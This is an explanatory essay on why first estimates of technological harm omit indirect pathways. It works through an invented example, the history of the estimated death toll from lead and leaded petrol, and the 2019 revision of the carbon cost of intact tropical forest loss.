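# Why early estimates of technological harms miss indirect pathways

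## What does a harm estimate count, and how can a pathway be missing from it?

A harm estimate is a figure for the damage that a technology, substance or activity does, such as deaths per year from a fuel additive or tonnes of carbon released by felling a forest. Governments use these figures to decide what to ban, tax or clean up. Scientists usually have to make the first estimate while the technology is new, before they know all the ways it reaches people, and later estimates are sometimes several times larger. The increase may come from better measurement of a harm that was already counted, or from adding a harm that the original calculation had no term for.

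### The sum over pathways

Harm estimates in very different fields share a skeleton. Analysts list the ways in which the technology hurts people. For each one they multiply the number of people it reaches by the extra risk that each of them bears, and then by a weight for how bad the outcome is. Then they add up the results:

H = (N₁ × r₁ × w₁) + (N₂ × r₂ × w₂) + … + (Nₖ × rₖ × wₖ)

Here H is the total harm, N the number of people exposed, r the added risk per person and w the weight, and each subscript stands for one way of being hurt. Analysts who count only deaths can set every weight to 1, but those who also count illness need a common unit. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the causes of death and illness worldwide, uses the disability-adjusted life year, which combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. For each risk,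 its researchers estimate the fraction of each linked disease that the risk accounts for, multiply the burden of that disease by the fraction, and add up the results. One of the project's papers, *Global, regional, and national progress towards the 2030 global nutrition targets*, describes this procedure for nutrition.

A total of this kind is an average, so a certain loss of 100 lives and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 give the same H. For this reason, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, rejected the formula "probability times consequence" and defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. Their objection matters most for rare disasters. But their definition also leaves out any pathway that isn't on the list.

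Each line of the sum is a pathway, a chain of causes from the technology to a harm. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), which assesses contaminated sites, breaks a pathway into five links in *Exposure Pathway Categories*: a source of contamination, a way for it to travel, a place where people meet it, a route into the body, and the people themselves. If any link is missing, nobody is harmed by that route. An indirect pathway runs through other people, institutions, markets or natural systems, or through a long delay. Cars harm people directly in collisions. They also cause indirect harm if shops move to the edge of town because most customers now drive, and people who used to walk to the shops become less healthy because they walk less.

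The boundary of an estimate determines which pathways, people, places and years analysts count. Every estimate needs one, and a narrow boundary is not in itself a mistake. For example, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the most common rules for corporate carbon accounts, describes two factors a company can use to calculate the emissions from a litre of petrol. The combustion factor covers only the burning of the fuel, while the life-cycle factor also covers its extraction, processing and transport. Both are correct, but treating the combustion factor as the total would leave out the emissions from those earlier stages.

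An endpoint is the outcome that an estimate measures. If the endpoint is deaths, the estimate leaves out children who lose IQ points but survive.

The baseline is what analysts assume would have happened without the technology or the damage, and the formula needs one because r is *extra* risk. The Global Burden of Disease paper *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* compares actual exposure to each risk factor with the level that would do people least harm. That level is zero for some risks but can't be for others, such as blood pressure. ExternE, a European project that put a money value on the side effects of energy production, ran two scenarios for each calculation, one with the emissions in question and one without, and traced the difference through air, soil and water to physical effects, both harmful and beneficial. The choice of reference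 scenario can change the answer because an extra tonne of some pollutants does more or less damage depending on how much is already in the air.

Feedback is a loop in which a harm strengthens or weakens its own cause. The formula handles feedback badly because it treats every N and r as fixed, while a loop keeps changing them. More elaborate methods have the same difficulty. One approach to modelling AI risk uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows link each variable to the variables that depend on it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a standard network cannot represent a loop without extensions, because its arrows may not run in a circle.

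### An invented example

Suppose a million people use a product, and over a year each has a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from it that they would not have if the product did not exist. The analysts count only deaths, so their estimate is 100. Because they took the risk from a study of limited size, they attach an interval of 80 to 120.

The product also harms people who never use it, but nobody has noticed. Ten million bystanders each face a 1 in 50,000 risk of being killed by it. That is a fifth of a user's risk, but there are ten times as many bystanders as users, so twice as many bystanders die.

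| Pathway | People exposed | Added risk | Deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (in the estimate) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Bystanders (not in the estimate) | 10,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 200 |
| Both | | | 300 |

With more money, the analysts could recruit more users, check death certificates and narrow the interval to between 95 and 105 deaths. Their estimate would still be a third of the true total of 300. For users alone to account for 300 deaths, the risk per user would have to be 3 in 10,000, which the study has correctly ruled out. The interval reflects only uncertainty about deaths among users, so more work on that part of the calculation won't bring the estimate near 300.

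More data can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the researchers measured users' risk by comparing them with people who don't use the product, and those people were the bystanders. The product also kills 1 in 50,000 of this comparison group. Subtracting that from the users' 1 in 10,000 lowers their apparent extra risk to 0.8 in 10,000, or 80 deaths. A very large study with this design would produce a very precise estimate of 80. The error comes from a baseline that overlooks a spillover, an effect of one person's use on somebody else.

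Life-cycle assessment adds up the emissions from making, using and disposing of a product. Because every supplier has suppliers of its own, analysts have to cut the chain somewhere. *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA* took an existing assessment and filled in the inputs it had cut off, using economy-wide data on what industries buy from one another. The average estimate of greenhouse gas emissions rose by 38%, while the standard deviation stayed at 3 to 4% of the average. The omitted emissions were therefore several times larger than the spread the calculation reported. When the researchers simulated better supplier data for ten of the inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty, the spread narrowed substantially. This was a single assessment, so the 38% doesn't show how much others leave out.

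### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the list

Nuclear engineers use the term *completeness uncertainty* for doubt about whether an estimate includes all the relevant pathways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) deals with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks a reactor accident into events and gives each a probability. The handbook distinguishes completeness uncertainty from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about values such as how often a pump fails, and from model uncertainty, which is doubt about how to represent a process, such as the behaviour of a pump's seals once cooling stops. In the invented example, the range from 80 to 120 expresses parameter uncertainty, while the bystanders fall under completeness uncertainty.

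Analysts often know that something is missing from an estimate. Drouin and colleagues describe contributors that engineers leave out because nobody has worked out a method for analysing them, or because the engineers think them negligible and have limited resources. Specialists disagree about how an assessment should handle the ageing of equipment and the way a plant's organisation affects its safety. When analysts know about a gap, they can still do a bounding calculation, in which they assume something close to the worst and check whether the missing item could matter. If the analysts in the example had suspected that bystanders were at risk, they could have used the users' risk as a ceiling. A risk of 1 in 10,000 across ten million people gives 1,000 deaths, ten times their whole estimate, which would have shown that the gap needed study. Analysts cannot do this for a gap that nobody suspects,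 so the handbook relies on other protections there, such as safety margins.

*Don't know, can't know* (2011), a paper on how to express uncertainty in risk analysis, makes the same distinction. Three of its five levels of uncertainty lie inside a model (chance events, parameters and the choice of model). The other two lie outside it and cover the inadequacies that modellers acknowledge and those that nobody knows about.

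Many pathways are suspected but not measured. ATSDR tells its assessors to class a pathway as "completed" when all five links are present, "eliminated" when a link is permanently missing, and "potential" when they cannot tell. In the agency's training scenario, a solvent depot opens in 1983 and soon has several large spills near three residents who drink from private wells. The residents first test the water in 2015 and find a toxic solvent in it. The pathway is "potential" for the 32 years in between, because nobody knows when the solvent arrived. An analyst who sums only the completed pathways enters zero for all of those years, and the total doesn't show whether that zero means "not measured" or "no harm".

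Large official estimates also leave out far more possible links than they include. *Burden of cancer in Africa, 1990–2023* reports that the 2023 round of the Global Burden of Disease study linked 88 risk factors to 159 health outcomes through 676 pairs, 50 of them new in that round. That is about 5% of the 13,992 possible pairs. Most of the others are presumably missing because no link exists, but the 50 additions show that a missing pair can also be a link that has not yet been included.

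Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 specialists, suggest that many current AI risk models may give lower bounds on harm, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. But they also warn that leaving out the interplay between attackers, defences and AI systems can make an estimate too high as well as too low. A gap in the list of scenarios also doesn't settle what to do. Kaplan and Garrick considered the objection that nobody should trust a study of reactor safety, since no list of accidents can be complete. They agreed that the list can't be complete but denied that this was a reason not to build reactors, because the list of scenarios for any alternative would be incomplete too.

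### Three reasons why a later figure can be larger

A new estimate can exceed an old one because analysts added a pathway, because they corrected a number on a pathway they had already counted, or because the harm itself grew. Published comparisons often mix the three. In the invented example, five years after the first estimate, researchers have discovered the risk to bystanders and found that the users' risk was always 1.2 in 10,000. The number of users has also doubled to two million, which has doubled the bystanders' risk to 1 in 25,000. The new estimate is 240 deaths among users and 400 among bystanders, or 640 in all, more than six times the old estimate of 100.

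Recomputing the old year with the new list and the corrected risk separates the growth in harm from the revisions to the estimate. The old year's figure becomes 120 plus 200, or 320 deaths, so the harm has doubled, from 320 to 640. The rest of the increase is revision, which added 220 deaths to the old year's figure, 20 from the correction and 200 from the added pathway.

Carbon accountants routinely do much the same. Under the GHG Protocol, a company must recalculate its base year, the year against which it measures progress, when a merger brings in a significant new source of emissions, when a better method changes the figure significantly, or when it discovers a serious error. It must not recalculate just because production has grown, since that is a real change in emissions. The rule applies to decreases as well as increases.

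Adding a pathway can also lower a total, because some pathways bring benefits or offset a harm. If the invented product had replaced a more dangerous one and prevented 150 deaths a year, the fuller total for the original year would be 150 deaths instead of 300.

Only the 200 deaths from the added pathway are relevant to why early estimates miss indirect harm. Leaded petrol, tropical forest loss, social media, ozone loss and reactor accidents can all look like examples of a harm that outgrew its first estimate, but the increase in each needs to be separated in this way before it counts as an example. The separation is not always clear, since researchers may revise the list of pathways and the numbers in the same paper.

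## Why did the estimated toll of lead rise so far after leaded petrol was introduced?

Leaded petrol contains a small amount of tetraethyl lead, which prevents knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites too early in an engine. It was sold from the early 1920s until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to give it up. In 1926 a US government committee studied the new fuel and found no good reason to ban it. A century later, the World Health Organization (WHO) attributes more than 3.5 million deaths a year to lead, according to Global Issues' *WHO urges faster action to end lead exposure which kills 3.5 million* (2026).

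The committee was judging only leaded petrol, while the WHO's figure covers lead from every source, including paint, water pipes, cookware and old batteries, so the gap between their findings does not measure how wrong the committee was. But much of the rise comes from health effects that earlier investigators did not look for, or assumed did not occur at ordinary levels of exposure.

### The hearing of 1925

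The first people to die were the workers who made the lead additive. In October 1924 a man at Standard Oil's laboratories in New Jersey began to hallucinate, became extremely paranoid and died within days. Four colleagues died over the next five days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, count at least six more deaths at DuPont and General Motors plants. Needleman was among the scientists who later fought the industry over leaded petrol, and their history takes that side.

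The manufacturers blamed the workers' carelessness and argued that the public faced no risk because exhaust fumes would expose them to far less lead. They had no measurements to support this. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, had warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. When the service's head, the Surgeon General, asked General Motors about it, the company's chief chemist replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to be free of detectable lead. General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the fuel on animals. The contract gave the right to approve drafts to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up to make the additive. The day after the fifth worker died, the bureau announced that the public was safe. Other scientists, including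 the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that it had tested too few animals for too short a time.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a hearing in Washington that brought the two sides together for less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, objected to the industry's use of deaths as the test of danger, because it missed people who survived with damaged minds or bodies. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department replied for the industry that 27 months of sales without reported poisonings showed the fuel was safe. His argument works only for harms that appear quickly and that doctors would recognise. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation,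 and a week earlier he had privately sympathised with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead.

After the hearing, a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage and filling-station attendants and factory workers. They found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might lead to "chronic degenerative disease" and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, according to Needleman and Gee, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors ran and paid for all the studies of the additive. Nobody estimated the harm to the public, and the government in effect treated it as zero, although its own committee had said the data were incomplete.

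### A threshold that kept falling

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who had spoken for the industry at the hearing, later ran a Cincinnati laboratory financed by Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. His case for leaded petrol depended on a threshold, a level of exposure below which lead is assumed to do no harm. He compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that the body could safely carry ordinary amounts. Critics pointed out that everyone at the plant breathed the fumes, so he looked for an unexposed group in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers too, but their food and utensils also contained it. Both comparison groups were exposed to lead, which hid part of the risk, as with the bystanders in the invented example.

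Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, supplied a better baseline in 1965. He took unusual care to keep modern lead out of his samples, which came from ancient mummies, Greenland ice and deep-sea fish. He concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Ethyl Corporation offered him research money, which he refused. The Public Health Service then let its long-standing contract with him lapse, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its contract too.

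In the 1960s US health authorities regarded a child's blood lead level as elevated at 60 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl). They lowered the threshold to 40 and then 30 in the 1970s and to 25 by 1985, and it is now 3.5. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025), a review, reports that US screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found 11% of children above 40 µg/dl and 2% above 80. A threshold of 60 would therefore have identified between 2% and 11% of them. A national survey between 1976 and 1980 found 99.8% of young children above 5 µg/dl, so practically every young child in the country had too much lead by today's standard. The change in the threshold alone multiplied the number of children counted as affected at least ninefold.

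In the 1970s, Needleman used newly available public money for research on children to test whether lead did harm below the threshold. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, so he collected the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children, which store lead as they grow, and compared the lead in them with the children's intelligence and behaviour. In 1979 he reported an average loss of about 5 IQ points. The industry called this small, but IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if a whole population's average drops to 95, the share below 70 rises from about 2.3% to about 4.8% and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to about 1%.

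Later researchers found IQ losses at blood lead levels below 10 µg/dl, and WHO now recognises no safe level. Thresholds still affect the totals. The 2019 Global Burden of Disease study counted lost IQ only if it put the child below the threshold for intellectual disability. World Bank economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana counted every IQ point lost by children under five in 2019. Their total was 765 million, nearly 80% above the previous estimate, according to Medical Xpress's *Lead poisoning causes far more death, IQ loss than thought* (2023).

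### The benefits that the EPA left out in 1985

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to limit lead in petrol in 1973, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust. The industry warned of a large loss of fuel, since lead was a cheap way to get more out of each barrel of oil. A full-page newspaper advertisement put the loss at a million barrels a day, more than 30 times the EPA's estimate of 30,000. Between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved the amount of lead they put in petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

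In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to cut the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon to 0.10. Its economic analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), counted savings on children's medical care and extra schooling, and savings unrelated to lead poisoning, such as reduced engine wear and less pollution from cars whose converters leaded fuel had damaged. It also made a separate estimate for adults, because new analyses of a national health survey had found higher blood pressure in men with more lead in their blood.

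Including blood pressure changed the estimated net benefit more than anything else in the calculation, raising the 1986 figure from about $1.3 billion to about $7.2 billion. The EPA did not rely on the larger figure because the blood pressure studies had only just appeared and other scientists had had little chance to review them. In its press release announcing the rule, EPA (1985) estimated savings of about $6 billion from 1985 to 1992 through lower maintenance, pollution and medical costs, and asked for more information on blood pressure.

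The EPA knew about this pathway, and its staff had already put a value on it. Leaving it out was a defensible choice about how much review new evidence needs, and the rule passed without it. Even the fuller calculation was narrow, because it counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths only among men aged 40 to 59, although women and older men also have heart attacks. It also assumed that lead harms the heart only through blood pressure, and researchers made the same assumption in global estimates for decades.

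### The missing route to the heart

Blood pressure is a mediator, an intermediate step through which a cause acts. This diagram shows the main routes from lead to the harms that researchers have counted, with their status in the 2019 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study:

```
Petrol, paint, pipes, cookware, batteries
  → air, dust, food, water
    → blood and bone
        → higher blood pressure → heart disease, stroke     COUNTED
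        → damaged, hardened arteries → heart disease, stroke     MISSING
        → child's brain → lower IQ     COUNTED ONLY BELOW A CUT-OFF
```

Five estimates of the deaths that lead causes worldwide in a year show how much the figure has moved:

| Estimate | Year of the deaths | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease, 2010 edition | 2010 | 0.67 million |
| Global Burden of Disease, 2019 edition | 2019 | 0.85 million |
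| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana | 2019 | 5.5 million |
| Global Burden of Disease, 2021 edition | 2021 | 1.5 million |
| Study in the journal JAMA, March 2026 | 2023 | 3.5 million |

The 2019 figure of 850,000 covers only deaths from high blood pressure, as WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure* (2023) explains. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, who produced the figure, regarded that link as well established. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana thought it was only a small part of what lead does to the heart. They took IHME's estimates of blood lead in 183 countries and applied a different risk calculation, which was based on US data and captured deaths through routes other than high blood pressure. The result was about 5.5 million deaths, with an interval of 2.3 to 8.3 million (Healio, 2023).

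This is more than six times the earlier figure of 850,000, but the two figures cover different routes by which lead causes death. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated deaths that the earlier calculation left out, so their figure doesn't correct the earlier one. The two add up to more than 6 million, though that total might count some deaths twice.

The estimated toll is so large because heart disease and stroke kill nearly 20 million people a year, so even a moderate increase in risk produces millions of deaths. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used a risk curve in which a person with a blood lead level of 5 µg/dl, roughly the average in low- and middle-income countries, is about 1.5 times as likely to die of heart disease. If everybody had that relative risk, lead would account for (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or one third, of heart deaths. The confidence interval on the 1.5 runs from 1.1 to 1.9, which gives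 a share between 9% and 47%. Their actual estimate was about 30% of all cardiovascular deaths.

US researchers had already made a similar revision for their own country. In a 2018 study, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues measured lead in American adults and followed them for a median of 19 years, during which 4,422 died. People at the 90th percentile of lead levels were 70% more likely to die of cardiovascular disease than people at the 10th. From this the researchers attributed an estimated 412,000 US deaths a year to lead, including 256,000 from cardiovascular disease, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Researchers attribute 250K annual CVD deaths in US to lead exposure*. The total was about ten times an earlier estimate that assumed no deaths at low exposure. The 2021 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study gave a much lower figure, about 35,000 cardiovascular deaths in high-income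 North America, which is mostly the United States.

That edition's global total was 1.48 million deaths, and *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its uncertainty interval as −0.18 million to 3.08 million. Because the interval includes zero, the statistical evidence the researchers used could not rule out the absence of an effect, though nobody thinks that lead saves lives. The interval for the 2010 edition was much narrower, at 0.58 to 0.78 million, and every later central estimate falls outside it.

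The harm also grew, but much too slowly to explain the increases in the table. Lin and colleagues applied one method to every year and estimated that deaths rose from 0.80 million in 1990 to 1.48 million in 2021, or about 2% a year. Population growth accounts for nearly all of the net increase. Ageing added about half as many deaths as population growth did, but falling risk at any given age roughly offset them. By contrast, the 2021 edition's total was about 75% higher than the 2019 edition's, for deaths only two years later, and the figure for 2023 is more than double the one for 2021. Nearly all of these increases came from revisions to the estimates.

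IHME's JAMA study attributed 3.5 million deaths in 2023 to lead. Unlike Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, it based its estimate on lead in bone. Lead stays in the blood for around 38 days before the body stores it in bone, so a retired person who grew up beside a busy road in 1970 can have little lead in the blood and a great deal in the skeleton. From data on more than 42,000 American adults, the study estimated that a bone level of 10 micrograms per gram raises the risk of cardiovascular death by 16% compared with pre-industrial levels, and a level of 25 by 41%. It also concluded that lead damages blood vessels and speeds up plaque build-up in arteries, as well as raising blood pressure. Lead moved from 18th to eighth place among the world's risk factors for death, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*.

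Official statements followed these revisions after a delay. WHO put the toll at about 1 million deaths a year in 2022, according to Philippine News Agency's *About 1M people die yearly due to lead poisoning* (2022), and at about 1.5 million in 2025, according to the Indian newspaper Greater Kashmir. WHO's *International Lead Poisoning Prevention Week* (2026) now cites IHME's 3.5 million. Someone who saw only these announcements might think that deaths from lead poisoning had more than tripled in four years.

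### How secure is the link to heart deaths?

Most of the evidence comes from observing people with different amounts of lead in their bodies and recording who dies. People with more lead may also smoke more, earn less or breathe dirtier air, and researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper from a working group of the European Society of Hypertension, argues that such risks cluster in the same people, so analysts should estimate the deaths due to these risks as a group instead of attributing a share to lead alone.

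The large estimates by Lanphear, by Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, and by the JAMA researchers all depend on surveys of Americans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. IHME's *Lead exposure and cardiovascular disease*, a catalogue entry for what appears to be the data behind the JAMA study, describes survey records from 1988 to 2013 linked to death records. Roy Harrison, an air pollution specialist at Birmingham University, called it "a huge jump of faith" to apply the American relationship to the whole world. He also noted that blood lead levels for many poor countries were estimated, not measured. Richard Fuller, who heads the anti-pollution charity Pure Earth, replied that surveys testing people's blood have mostly found more lead than the modelled levels. That would make the 5.5 million estimate too low. Michael Brauer, who led the lead estimates for the 2019 Global Burden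 of Disease study, also questioned the 5.5 million estimate but agreed that deaths among adults deserved more attention.

Natural experiments can avoid confounding because they use differences in exposure that have little to do with how people live. *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a US think tank, counts eleven such studies of lead and children's test scores but only two of lead and adult deaths. In one of those two, Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik studied the leaded fuel that racing cars burned at US tracks. Exposure raised the share of children with more than 10 µg/dl of lead in their blood from 0.92% to 1.08%, and added 37 cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people to an average of 1,845.

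The think tank's analysis used this result to check the 5.5 million estimate. Assuming a shape for the distribution of blood lead, it converted the change in the share of children above 10 µg/dl into a change of 0.1 µg/dl in average blood lead. Going from zero to 5 µg/dl is fifty times as much, so multiplying the 37 extra deaths per 100,000 by 50 gives 1,850. That doubles the average death rate, a relative risk of 2.0, which is somewhat above the 1.5 in the observational data.

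This supports a large effect, but the calculation is fragile. It assumes that every microgram does equal damage, although the observational curve is not a straight line, and it scales up a tiny measured difference fiftyfold. If the tracks had actually raised average blood lead by 0.2 µg/dl, the relative risk would be 1.5, and an increase of 0.4 µg/dl would make it only 1.25.

In the other study, Jason Fletcher and Hamid Noghanibehambari used a city's distance from the nearest lead manufacturer to predict how much lead the city put in its water pipes. Early-life exposure to lead pipes shortened lives by about 1%. The study had no blood measurements, so it cannot confirm any particular death toll. Experiments on mice and a plausible biological mechanism also support a causal link, and a 2021 editorial in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* concluded that cause and effect had been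 proven. The think tank's author mostly agreed but wanted one or two more natural experiments, preferably from poorer countries, where most of the estimated deaths occur.

It is therefore reasonable to accept that lead kills adults through heart disease, and not only by raising blood pressure. The number of deaths is much less certain. *Lead Poisoning* (Bellinger, 2024), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, repeated the estimate of 5.5 million, but the latest IHME estimate is about a third lower.

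### Mental illness and crime

Researchers have also counted outcomes other than death and IQ. UVA Today's *Generation X Is in the Bullseye for Lead Exposure* (2025) reported a 2024 study that attributed 151 million mental disorders in the United States to childhood lead exposure. The study concentrated on the generation that grew up when leaded petrol was at its peak. Rather than diagnosing cases, the researchers reconstructed past blood lead levels from surveys and records of petrol use, then applied associations between lead and psychiatric symptoms from other studies. Any confounding in those associations would also bias the 151 million figure, and no separate count of disorders exists to check it against.

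Researchers have tested the claim about crime more thoroughly. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers described antisocial behaviour in children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning, and Needleman later found an association between lead and antisocial behaviour in adolescents. Violent crime in the United States rose and then fell about two decades after children's exposure to petrol lead did the same. In 2007 the economist Jessica Reyes compared US states that had removed lead from petrol at different speeds, and estimated that the phase-out alone had cut violent crime by about 56% between 1992 and 2002.

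In a 2022 meta-analysis, Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies. They found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often, which inflates the average published effect. After correcting for it, they still found that lead increases crime, but they attributed only 7% to 28% of the fall in US homicide to the decline in lead. An estimate of lead's total harm that included crime based on the early studies would therefore be too high.

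### Petrol's part in the total

None of the global death tolls separates petrol from other sources. The JAMA researchers estimated exposure from all sources combined, though they attribute much of the long-term burden to past petrol use. Worldwide, lead in people's bones peaked around 2001, long after most rich countries had begun to phase out leaded fuel. Chen and colleagues calculate that at least half of the world's population in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead levels that would prompt action today.

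Newer exposure has other causes. About 85% of the lead now produced worldwide goes into lead-acid batteries, and informal workshops that recycle them contaminate the surrounding areas. Pure Earth found high rates of contamination in metal pots, ceramics, paint and cosmetics from 25 developing countries. Old petrol lead still gets into the air when wind and traffic stir up polluted soil. It supplies about 30% to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles but only 4% to 9% in India, according to Chen and colleagues. Petrol's share of the deaths therefore probably varies a good deal with age and country, and it cannot be calculated by subtracting one published total from another. But lead does the same damage to an artery whether it came from petrol or a cooking pot, so the route the 2019 estimate left out also adds to petrol's toll.

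## Why did fuller accounting multiply the carbon cost of losing intact forest by six?

Tropical forests store carbon in their wood, leaves and soil. When people clear a forest, the trees burn or rot, and much of that carbon enters the air as carbon dioxide. *The last frontiers of wilderness* (Potapov, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) defines an intact forest landscape as at least 500 square kilometres of forest and naturally treeless land where satellites detect no human activity. These landscapes cover 20% of the tropical forest area but hold 40% of its above-ground carbon. In 2019 an international team re-estimated the carbon cost of the intact tropical forest lost between 2000 and 2013 at about six times the ordinary figure.

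Some of the increase came from damage that the ordinary count leaves out, much as early estimates left out some of the ways lead harms the heart. But the largest part came from changing the baseline to include the carbon that the lost forests would have absorbed by 2050.

### The ordinary count

The ordinary count multiplies the area of forest that people clear by the carbon each hectare held. In the satellite data that World Resources Institute's *Data and Methods* describes, a patch counts as lost only if its tree canopy falls from more than 30% cover to about zero. A patch that loses only some of its trees still counts as forest, so the total leaves out the carbon it lost.

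Incomplete accounting can miss much of the carbon lost to selective logging. Loggers in the tropics usually take only 1 to 20 trees per hectare because few species sell, but removing each tree can severely damage another 10 to 20, according to Putz, Zuidema and colleagues (2008) in *Improved Tropical Forest Management for Carbon Retention*. In a Malaysian forest, conventional logging released more than 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

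Specialists already knew about this gap. Putz and colleagues warned that carbon losses from degradation, meaning damage that thins a forest without removing it, could be as large as those from deforestation. *Generating carbon finance through avoided deforestation* reported an estimate that including degradation raised emissions from the Amazon by 25%. But most satellites could not detect thinning, and the negotiators of the Kyoto climate treaty had dropped forest management because they worried about the cost and feasibility of monitoring it. They left out a known pathway, as the EPA did with blood pressure in 1985.

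### What the 2019 study added

Maxwell, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Degradation and forgone removals increase the carbon impact of intact forest loss*, began with the ordinary count. They took maps of clearing inside intact tropical forest and calculated the carbon released at once, which came to 0.34 petagrams (a petagram is a billion tonnes). Then they added four items:

| Item | How the team estimated it |
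|---|---|
| Selective logging | Used new roads as a sign of where loggers were working, then simulated the carbon loss |
| Edge effects | Mapped new forest edges beside recent clearings, then simulated the carbon loss |
| Loss of seed-dispersing animals | Inferred it from greater exposure to hunting, then simulated the change in the forest |
| Forgone removals | Assumed that intact forest would go on absorbing carbon until 2050 |

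The maps therefore came from satellites, but the team used models to estimate the added carbon. For the first three items, it estimated how much carbon the damage would release between 2013 and 2050.

The fuller accounting gave a total of 2.12 petagrams, or about two years of the world's emissions from land-use change, with a range of 1.00 to 2.85. The ordinary figure was 0.34 petagrams, with a range of 0.21 to 0.37 that covered only uncertainty about the carbon released by clearing. The ranges don't overlap, so the increase is substantial even at the cautious end, but the lowest fuller figure is less than three times the highest ordinary one.

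The paper's title says that the impact increases "by 626%", but the new figure is 626% of the old one, a rise of about 526%. The University of Queensland (2019), where Maxwell worked, announced a "626 per cent increase" but also quoted Maxwell saying, correctly, that the impact was more than six times worse. Scientific American's *The Carbon Bomb*, an opinion piece about the study, repeated the mistake. A 626% rise would have brought the total to about 2.5 petagrams.

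### A new baseline and a date

Tom Evans, a co-author of the study, compared the forgone carbon absorption to the earnings an injured worker loses for years after an accident. He called it the biggest part of the picture for intact forests, according to the World Economic Forum's *Carbon emissions from tropical forest loss underestimated, scientists say* (2019).

By a rough estimate, the carbon that the lost forest would have absorbed makes up about half of everything the team added. Intact tropical forests absorb about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to Mongabay's *Paris accord impossible to implement if tropical forest loss not stopped* (2019). That contains about 0.27 billion tonnes of carbon, or half a tonne for each of the 549 million hectares that remained in 2013. At that rate, the 49 million hectares lost since 2000, an area about the size of Spain, would have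 absorbed some 24 million tonnes of carbon a year, or 0.9 petagrams (billion tonnes) between 2013 and 2050.

This number comes from assuming that the forest would otherwise survive and keep growing, and from choosing 2050 as the end date, not from discovering a new flow of carbon. The forgone carbon would be 0.4 petagrams if the calculation stopped in 2030 and 2.1 petagrams, as much as the study's entire total, if it ran to 2100. The ordinary count would be 0.34 petagrams in either case.

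The arithmetic also assumes that all 49 million hectares stopped absorbing carbon, although most of that land probably still had trees on it. The 0.34 petagrams released by clearing averages only 7 tonnes per hectare over that area. Undisturbed rainforest in the Americas holds roughly 110 tonnes per hectare above ground, according to satellite measurements in *Human degradation of tropical moist forests is greater than previously estimated* (Bourgoin, Ceccherini and colleagues, 2024). At that density, the carbon released would account for only about 3 million hectares of felled forest. The rest no longer qualified as intact because it showed signs of human activity or because clearings and roads had cut it into blocks that were too small. If only the felled 3 million hectares had stopped absorbing carbon, the forgone carbon would be less than 0.1 petagrams. The forgone carbon, which is the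 largest item in the revision, therefore depends heavily on how well damaged forest keeps growing.

### Should an estimate include carbon that a forest never absorbed?

The argument for counting this carbon is that the forest would have absorbed it if people had left it alone, so the air now holds more carbon than it otherwise would. Leaving it out can also steer spending towards planting trees over protecting old forest, because planting projects get credit for the carbon their trees will absorb in future. REDD+, a United Nations scheme that rewards countries for keeping forests standing, concentrates on places with a history of rapid clearing. Remote intact forest gets less attention, according to Mongabay's *Carbon emissions from loss of intact tropical forest a ticking time bomb* (2019).

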